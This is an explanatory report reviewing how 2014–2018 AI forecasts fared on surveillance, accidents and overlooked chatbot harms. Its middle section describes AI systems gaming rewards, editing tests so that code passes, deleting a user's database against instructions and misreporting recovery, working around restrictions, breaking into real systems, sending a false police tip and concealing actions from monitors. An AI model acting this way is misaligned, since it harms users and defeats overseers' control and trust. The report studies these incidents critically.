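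The fictional Avinash had planned a protest, but the real platform mostly flagged Uyghurs and other Muslims for ordinary behaviour or religious practice. Brundage and colleagues had argued that authoritarian states already collected data on most citizens but found it too costly to use, and that AI would lower the cost. Unlike the fictional system, the real one needed a great deal of human labour. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang had advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year or so after a new Communist Party chief took over there in August 2016. Much of the app's work was telling officials what to type in, and many of its rules were simple enough to need no machine learning.

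### Face recognition in other states

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and stopped him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of face-recognition cameras. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. That year Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had helped Moscow police detain hundreds of protesters.

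Iran has used cameras and face recognition to enforce its headscarf law, according to UN investigators. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019 and 97 in 2022, out of nearly 180. He included any use, from scanning number plates to tracking dissidents, so the count is good evidence that the technology spread but not that repression did.

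Better evidence on repression comes from China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues compared police purchases with records of unrest. Local governments bought more face-recognition technology after protests. Places that had bought more of it later had fewer protests in conditions that usually encourage them, such as good weather.

In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues thought American surveillance tools "could easily be turned to more surveillant ends". By 2025 ICE agents were scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app, and the government was using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for grounds to revoke their visas.

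### Language models as monitors and censors

Language models have removed much of the labour that Xinjiang's system needed. If a censor earns $40 a day and can read 2,000 posts in that time, reading a million posts costs $20,000. At ten cents per million tokens (fragments of words), a small model can read a million posts of 100 tokens each for about $10.

Several findings suggest that Chinese officials are interested in using language models for surveillance and censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police. In October 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently linked to the Chinese government, that had been used to ask ChatGPT for help planning monitoring tools, including a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. In February 2026 OpenAI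 described a user, apparently a Chinese police official, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to harass critics abroad, which involved hundreds of staff.

OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the proposed Uyghur system, and it can see only what people type into its own products. Nobody outside these governments knows how many people they have arrested because a language model flagged a post.

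### Claims that could have failed

These warnings proved fairly accurate, largely because they were based on systems that agencies had already bought. ProPublica had court records, and Campolo and colleagues had contracts and product announcements, so they didn't need to guess whether the technology would work or whether anyone would want it.

A critic could say that this isn't forecasting at all. ProPublica's article fits that description, since it covered scores from 2013 and 2014. But several of the other claims were about growth, and could have turned out wrong:

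- **Immigration data:** Campolo and colleagues expected the new platform to be working by late 2017. Whittaker and colleagues reported the next year that ICE was using it for deportations.
- **Face recognition:** San Francisco banned its use by city agencies, including the police, in 2019, and other cities followed. In 2020 IBM left the business, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. The spread could have ended there, but police bought from other companies.
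- **Emotion recognition:** Whittaker and colleagues wrote that software for reading emotions from faces was "on the rise". The hiring company HireVue then dropped its facial analysis, Microsoft withdrew its emotion-reading tools in 2022, and the EU has banned such software in most workplaces and schools since February 2025.

The retreat from emotion recognition counts against a forecast of steady growth, but the warning may have helped cause that retreat. Whittaker and colleagues had called for strict limits and argued that the science was unsound, and Microsoft and the EU later gave similar reasons for restricting the technology.

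### Verdicts on bias and surveillance

| Claim | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica: COMPAS makes different errors about black and white defendants | None | Already present | Right about the errors; whether they are unfair depends on the measure |
| O'Neil: feedback loops in policing | None | Cannot be scored | Plausible mechanism, little direct evidence |
| AI Now reports: biased decisions spread in government and hiring | July 2026, on a generous reading | Already present; further spread on time | Right about the victims; officials' choices often did more harm than the software |
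| Brundage and colleagues: automated monitoring suppresses dissent | February 2023 | Already present in Xinjiang; on time in Russia | Right about the perpetrators; in Xinjiang, religion and ethnicity mattered more than dissent |

Reducing one of these harms can make the other worse. Software that recognises every race equally well should lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it also lets a government track more of its critics, such as Glukhin, whom Moscow's cameras apparently identified correctly.

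## Accidents from systems pursuing the wrong goal

In an accident, software does harm that its makers did not want, whereas Moscow's cameras harmed Glukhin by doing what the police wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the typical accident as one where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper's six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and much of the recent evidence on such accidents concerns that company's models.

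### The cleaning robot

The paper sorts accidents into five kinds and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its designers rewarded it for cleaning and forgot about vases.
- **Gaming the reward:** a robot rewarded for an office free of messes switches off its own vision, so that it finds none.
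- **Oversight too costly to give often:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Nobody has time to answer a question about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers.
- **Unsafe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** the robot uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

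Side effects and reward gaming come from giving the system the wrong goal. Accidents during exploration or in unfamiliar conditions can happen even when the goal is right, because the system has learned too little or learned in different conditions.

The vase looks easy to protect. A designer could subtract a penalty for changing the room:

reward = R − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here R is the reward for cleaning, d(s, s₀) is the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But d also grows when an office worker moves a chair, so the robot can reduce its penalty by stopping her. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That works until the robot is carrying a heavy box, because then doing nothing would mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could list every possible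 disruption in advance.

### The boat race

Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave a real example of reward gaming. The company had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players. Amodei and his co-author Jack Clark called this "harmless and amusing" in a game, but warned that imperfect measures of success could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

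DeepMind (2020) traced the problem to the way the game rewards partial progress. Such rewards are safe if a player loses them by going backwards. Suppose each marker along the course is worth 10 points more than the one before. A boat that goes from marker 3 to marker 5 gains 20 points and loses them if it returns, so it earns nothing by ending where it started. The targets in CoastRunners gave points each time the boat circled back to them, so circling scored more than finishing.

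### What the authors expected and what the sceptics denied

Amodei and colleagues gave no dates. They wrote of reward gaming, "In today's relatively simple systems these problems may not occur", and added that designers could often fix such problems without much harm. They expected accidents to matter more as trends continued toward wider use of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), more complex surroundings and greater autonomy.

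"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) called small accidents "a very concrete threat" once machine learning controlled industrial processes, health systems and other critical technology, but described the risk of larger ones as "more difficult to gauge". It saw relatively little potential for harm in systems that only made recommendations to people.

Some well-known researchers thought worries about dangerous AI were premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The Stanford panel made a narrower claim, though it is often read the same way. AI100's summary said that AI was not "an imminent threat to humankind", and its next sentence explained that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The panel was therefore denying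 that AI would soon endanger humanity as a whole by pursuing its own aims, not that a badly designed system could hurt people.

GeekWire took the report to mean that readers could put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least 15 years, but the panel had chosen 2030 as the horizon for its study of city life, not as the end of a safe period.

Amodei and colleagues could have agreed with the panel's sentence. They wrote that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, which could make the discussion too speculative.

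### Mostly games and simulations until 2021

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected the early cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She included only systems that used a clear trick to meet the literal objective without doing what the designer wanted, and left out those that merely found poor solutions. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries, most of them from games, simulations or laboratory experiments. In one, a simulated robot arm had to bring a block to a spot on a table, and learned to move the table instead. In another, the owner of a real cleaning robot rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper at the back.

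The list is good evidence that reward gaming is common to very different learning methods, but it can't show how often gaming happens or how much harm it does. People submitted examples because they found them funny, and a researcher watching a simulation is more likely to notice gaming than a company whose software has thousands of customers.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five kinds of accident with real failures of systems in use. They chose the Uber and Tesla deaths of 2016 and 2018 as examples of unsafe exploration, because both companies were using public roads to improve unfinished software. The companies were experimenting, but the cars themselves were not trying out risky manoeuvres to learn from them, the way the robot does with its mop.

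Raji and Dobbe's example of costly oversight was IBM's Watson, which a Texas cancer centre had spent $62 million trying to turn into an adviser for doctors. Its developers couldn't get patient records because of privacy law, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles, and the resulting advice was often too general to use. The project closed before any doctor used it to treat a patient. Raji and Dobbe concluded that such failures come mostly from engineering practice and from how companies treat the people affected, causes that a theory about goals and rewards leaves out.

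Social media feeds may be the largest case of a wrong goal from those years, because they rank posts by predicted reactions rather than satisfaction. But if the companies wanted people to keep scrolling, this was not an accident, since the software did what they intended.

### Language models that cheat on coding tests

Reward gaming became a practical problem when developers trained language models to write software. Developers commonly reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, so code that does nothing except pass the tests also earns the reward.

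*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured how often models cheat on programming tasks. It altered the tests for existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions will fail these tests, so any pass is evidence of cheating, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in a set based on real software projects, although the prompts were worded to discourage cheating. Models cheated less on a set of shorter, self-contained problems.

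The 54% applies only to impossible tasks. If one in 50 tasks at a software company were impossible in this way, a model that cheated on 54% of them would cheat on about 1% of all tasks (0.02 × 0.54 ≈ 0.011). More capable models generally cheated more, as Amodei and colleagues had expected. But Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

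### Agents that deleted their users' data

The best-known case of deleted data came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's programming agent and had told it to make no changes, but it erased a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly wrote that the data could not be restored. The same month, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files while moving them to a new folder. Its command to create the folder had failed, but it continued as if the folder existed, and each file it moved overwrote the one before.

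Developers now test for this kind of behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports that in one set of programming tests Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40 to 48% of cases, and the later Claude Mythos Preview in 18 to 25%. The testers wrote the start of each model's response, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, which could still mean dozens per million.

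### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described actions Claude models had taken on other people's websites and servers. The models had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

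On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. The omission illustrates the difficulty of listing in advance every harmful action a system should avoid.

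Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". No outsider has confirmed this. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

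Anthropic considered several earlier incidents much more serious. In July it disclosed that some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) puts the total at four. In each, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and the targets were real.

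The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a misunderstanding about the internet does not explain what happened. The institute had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic's generally released models carry, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customers. In September OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models.

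### How well the five kinds fit

| Incident | Closest kind | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models cheat on coding tests | Gaming the reward | Hardly anywhere, though a model in use earns no reward and is repeating habits from training |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Side effects | The user had forbidden any changes |
| Gemini CLI overwrites files | Unfamiliar conditions | Nothing was unusual; the software missed its own error |
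| Claude sends a false police tip | Side effects, with some unsafe exploration | Sending the form was the task, not damage done on the way to it |
| Claude reaches data without paying | Side effects | The fee was a barrier that the model worked around, not something it had overlooked |
| Claude breaks into real systems | Unfamiliar conditions | In four cases, people had given it false information about where it was |

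The difficulty of checking so much AI output by hand explains why people found the incidents late, so it isn't listed in the table as a cause. After its first search missed one break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and software picked out 9.2 million for a closer look. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so the company had Claude review them. Amodei and colleagues had described the same difficulty, though mostly in giving feedback during training.

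The vase example least resembles the real incidents in its treatment of rules. The imaginary robot breaks the vase because nobody told it not to, while Replit's agent ignored a clear instruction. In the most common pattern in Anthropic's October report, which the company calls "persistence", Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

A later idea comes closer to explaining the incidents of 2025 and 2026. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers reward exactly the right thing. In one experiment, a program had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned to follow another player that already knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a player that went the wrong way, the program kept following and lost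 points. It could still move around well, but it had learned to follow the other player rather than work out the order. A coding agent may similarly learn to finish the task because finishing was nearly always right in training, and then keep going when it should stop. Nobody has shown that this caused the incidents.

The robot was a natural choice in 2016, when researchers mostly applied reinforcement learning to games and machines that move. Language models, which pick up common sense from text, can explain why a wet mop doesn't belong in an electrical outlet. At first they only produced words, so they were among the systems the paper treated as fairly safe. They could cause accidents of this kind once companies connected them to browsers, files and databases.

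### Verdicts on accidents

| Claim | Horizon | Timing | Form | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: small accidents as systems gain autonomy | None | Cannot be scored | Right about side effects; wrong about the robot, and agents often broke explicit rules | Small, as expected |
| Amodei and colleagues: reward gaming becomes more common | None | Cannot be scored | Right, most clearly in programming | Mostly bad code; nobody has counted the cost |
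| AI100: AI is no imminent threat to humankind | None stated | Not yet, as the panel expected | Right about the following years; it made no claim about accidents | No harm on that scale |

Apart from deaths involving automated driving, the known damage is slight: lost files, a database that its owner recovered, a tip in a spam folder and some intrusions that Anthropic reported to the victims. This is partly because many of the incidents happened in tests, where someone would eventually read the record. In some tests, models have concealed what they were doing from the people or software checking on them. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A user who gives an agent access to the only copy of a company's records may have no such monitor, and can lose them all in a few seconds.

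## Harms the forecasts hardly mentioned

So far, people have mostly lost files and data when AI agents ignored instructions. Families and state governments now blame ordinary conversations with chatbots for deaths. None of the nine documents from 2014–2018 included this among its main harms. The same is true of five other problems that were prominent by 2025 and 2026: emotional dependence on companion apps, schoolwork done by AI, invented citations in court filings, the use of copyrighted work to train models, and local opposition to data centres.

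### The first chatbot cases

The earliest well-documented case involved a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. Chail was psychotic and had been looking for ways to get near the royal family before he installed the app, so the chatbot went along with his delusion but didn't start it.

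The first widely reported death came in early 2023, when a Belgian man killed himself after talking with a chatbot about climate change for six weeks. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the two sides later settled. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, and more families sued the company that November. One of the November suits concerns a student named Shamblin, who started using ChatGPT for homework help, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people and romanticised suicide in a four-hour conversation before he died.

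By December 2026 one San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. They could then win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families' task would be harder.

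### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

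Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight have the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore much weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also argue that OpenAI made its models flattering and human-sounding to keep people using them. Other plaintiffs have made a similar argument about social media. A state generally doesn't have to prove that a product caused a particular death to win a case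 about misleading consumers, so the courts could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether ChatGPT has caused any deaths.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. But the campaign group Common Sense Media tested the version in October and found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

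### How common the problem is

OpenAI has the most data. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
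| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows count people in distress, whatever the cause. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so any product with 800 million users will have many users who are psychotic. The estimates are also very sensitive to false alarms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

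A better measure of harm would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people. In automated tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in normal use should be much lower than 9%.

Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, often by feeding delusions. That is about one patient in 1,400. The true number is probably higher, because staff would have written about a chatbot only if it came up. The records end in June 2025, and far fewer people used chatbots in the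 earlier years.

### Whether chatbots cause it

The most detailed collection of cases comes from a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the group's reports. The researchers judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a suicide. Because the sample includes only people who reported harm, the study can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

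Most of the cases with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, which it soon withdrew, and also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. The timing is consistent with agreeable chatbots feeding delusions, but it may also reflect when the reports were collected. The group started collecting them in August 2025, and people are more likely to report something that has just happened.

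Individual suicides are also hard to interpret because some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if it had no effect. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 800 million users, and some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. Even when a transcript shows that ChatGPT answered one of them badly, it can't establish whether that person would otherwise have lived.

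*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and concluded that the causal link between chatbots' bad answers and users' mental health "remains unresearched". Most studies of chatbots as mental health support tested them on invented patients. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that the popular name "AI psychosis" is disputed because most of the patients have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often come with psychosis.

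Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They could be wrong, as could a grieving family who believes a chatbot contributed to a suicide. There is good evidence that chatbots have encouraged delusions and mishandled crises, but nobody knows whether they have raised or lowered the total number of suicides.

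### Companion apps

Many Replika users were distressed in February 2023, when the company behind the app stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations. Some described the change as losing a partner. This was early evidence that people could become so attached to a chatbot that a software update would hurt them.

In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The survey measured use, and most users may be fine. OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes closer to measuring dependence, but it covers only ChatGPT.

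Lonely people are more likely to seek out companion apps, which makes the apps' effects hard to isolate. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people.

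*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no significant effect on users' social lives, and the word games were more habit-forming. But volunteers told to chat for three weeks may differ from people who choose to do so for years. The paper also describes an audit of six popular companion apps. When users tried to say goodbye, five of the apps used emotional manipulation, such as making people feel guilty.

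### Schoolwork and invented citations

Teachers began catching students handing in essays written by ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. In a 2025 survey of British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, 88% had used AI in some way for assessed work, and 18% had put AI-generated text directly into it. British universities recorded only about five proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, so they probably miss most of the cheating.

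The harm to learning depends on how students use the software. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different help with their maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Diel and colleagues found that other experiments also suggest a loss of performance, but that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects.

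Lawyers have made a similar mistake in public. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Chatbots can do this because they produce likely-sounding text, and a plausible case name is easy to generate. By the spring of 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 1,000 such incidents in his worldwide database, many involving people without a lawyer. His count leaves out inventions that no judge noticed, but it is tiny compared with the millions of cases courts handle.

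### Copyright and data centres

The first major lawsuit over training AI on copyrighted material came in 2020, when the publisher Thomson Reuters sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using its legal summaries to build a search tool. By the end of 2025, copyright owners had brought more than 50 cases against AI companies in the United States. The largest settlement is Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that worked on the case, describes it as the first settlement of a certified copyright class action against an AI company.

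The payment was for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal. The amount therefore doesn't measure how much authors lose when a model learns from their work. Courts still disagree about whether such training needs permission.

Residents objected to data centres years before chatbots became popular. Apple announced one in Athenry, Ireland, in 2015 and dropped the plan in 2018 after local people challenged it in court. A dispute more clearly about AI began in 2024 in Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects blocked or delayed in three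 months of 2025. That total exaggerates what opponents achieved, because a project delayed by a few months counts at its full value.

### What people had written by 2018

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw these harms coming decades earlier. At MIT in the 1960s, he built ELIZA, a program that turned users' statements into questions. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that he was surprised people found it comforting. In a 1976 book, he wrote that brief contact with it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also opposed using such programs to treat mental illness.

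There were newer warnings about companionship too. The psychologist Sherry Turkle argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that people were starting to accept machines as substitutes for other people. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that millions of young people in China were chatting with Xiaoice, a Microsoft program, often when they felt low. The Stanford panel came fairly close to this concern in 2016, when it worried that AI might reduce contact between people.

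Two other documents came close to predicting that people would become attached to chatbots. Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust through long conversations, but as tools for criminals to deceive them. Their report did not cover unintended harm. In Pew Research Center's survey, the psychologist Pamela Rutledge argued that some work would stay human because an app could dial your mother's number and send her flowers but couldn't "emotionally connect with her". Users can become attached to software even if she is right that it feels nothing.

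The forecast about schoolwork was the most precise. The history essay in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also had to pass plagiarism detectors, so whoever wrote the task had evidently thought about students handing in such essays. The researchers' combined forecast was that AI would manage this in 2026, three or four years later than it did. The survey had no question about the effect on schools.

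Specialists had also noticed the beginnings of the other problems. In 2016 the *Guardian* reported authors' complaints that Google had trained software on 11,000 novels without asking, and the next year the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel predicted a copyright crisis over machine learning. By 2018 researchers were calling it "hallucination" when translation software produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. That year Kate Crawford, co-author of the first AI Now report, and Vladan Joler traced the minerals, labour and energy behind a single Amazon smart speaker. But electricity use by American data centres had barely grown since 2010, so a forecast of local fights over power would have seemed odd.

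Anyone who searches decades of writing for early warnings will find some, but most would not have helped a government prepare. Only the essay task had a date. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, made a more useful prediction when he suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, but that was in 2023, when ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users.

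### What the missed harms have in common

Most of these harms come from very large numbers of people using a general-purpose product in ordinary ways. They can occur without an attacker or a replaced worker. Shamblin, for example, started by using it for homework, and the lawyers in New York were looking for precedents.

A rare harm can still affect many people if a product has enough users. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A year-long trial with 10,000 people would probably find no cases, but among 800 million users the chatbot would harm 8,000 a year.

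| Harm | Who is hurt | Where the pattern fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion and suicide | Users and their families | Hardly anywhere, though the alleged help to mass shooters does involve an attacker |
| Dependence on companions | Users | Many of the apps are made specifically for companionship |
| AI schoolwork | Students | Some users are deliberately breaking a rule |
| Invented citations | Lawyers, clients and courts | Hardly anywhere |
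| Copyright | Authors and artists | The dispute is mainly about training, before anyone uses the product |
| Data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | The harm comes from building and powering the product |

The disputes over copyright and data centres differ most from the other harms, because the people affected may never use a chatbot. Copyright also overlaps with the older fear of job loss, since many illustrators and writers worry that models trained on their work will replace them. Like the other harms, both disputes are tied to the scale of the systems. A program trained for one narrow task might need a few thousand examples and a single computer, whereas a general-purpose chatbot needs millions of books and web pages and enough electricity for a small city.

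## Why some forecasts missed

The forecasters of 2014–2018 were about right on voice fraud and far too early on driverless cars, and they said almost nothing about chatbots and suicide. At least six explanations could account for this uneven record. People proposed them after seeing the results, so each fits some cases. Testing them fairly also means looking for the cases each one doesn't fit.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found few. Very few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts did better than others. It is also hard to tell why the AI forecasts missed. Driverless trucks, for example, combine heavy machinery, regulation and rare emergencies, so their delay fits several explanations equally well.

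### Abilities mistaken for harms

Experts may have been predicting what AI would be able to do, while readers thought they were predicting harm. If so, the forecasts should be accurate about AI's abilities, and the harm should come later or not at all. Hinton's forecast fits this explanation, because software learned to read mammograms as well as specialists but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

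Older forecasts of abilities have also done well. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten US Army scientists rated how far the forecasts had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A technology counted if a tested prototype existed or it was on sale, even if no army had used it in battle.

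Kott and Perconti contrast this with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. But Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2015 for 2025 would succeed only if the event came between 2022 and 2028, whereas Kott and Perconti would have accepted any date up to 2025. Some of the gap therefore comes from Fye and colleagues' stricter rule about dates.

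The forecast about mathematics counts against this explanation. Researchers were predicting only an ability when they estimated when AI would match the best Putnam contestants, and their estimate was about 25 years too late. The Pew survey's results don't fit the explanation either, because Pew asked experts directly about lost jobs and nearly half expected a net loss.

### Software, machines and permits

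Harms that need only software should spread faster than harms that need physical machines, because a new program can reach millions of people within days, while a new vehicle needs factories, permits and insurance. This explanation would be wrong if harms involving machines had generally arrived just as early. Deepfakes and chatbots spread quickly and driverless trucks slowly, consistent with this explanation.

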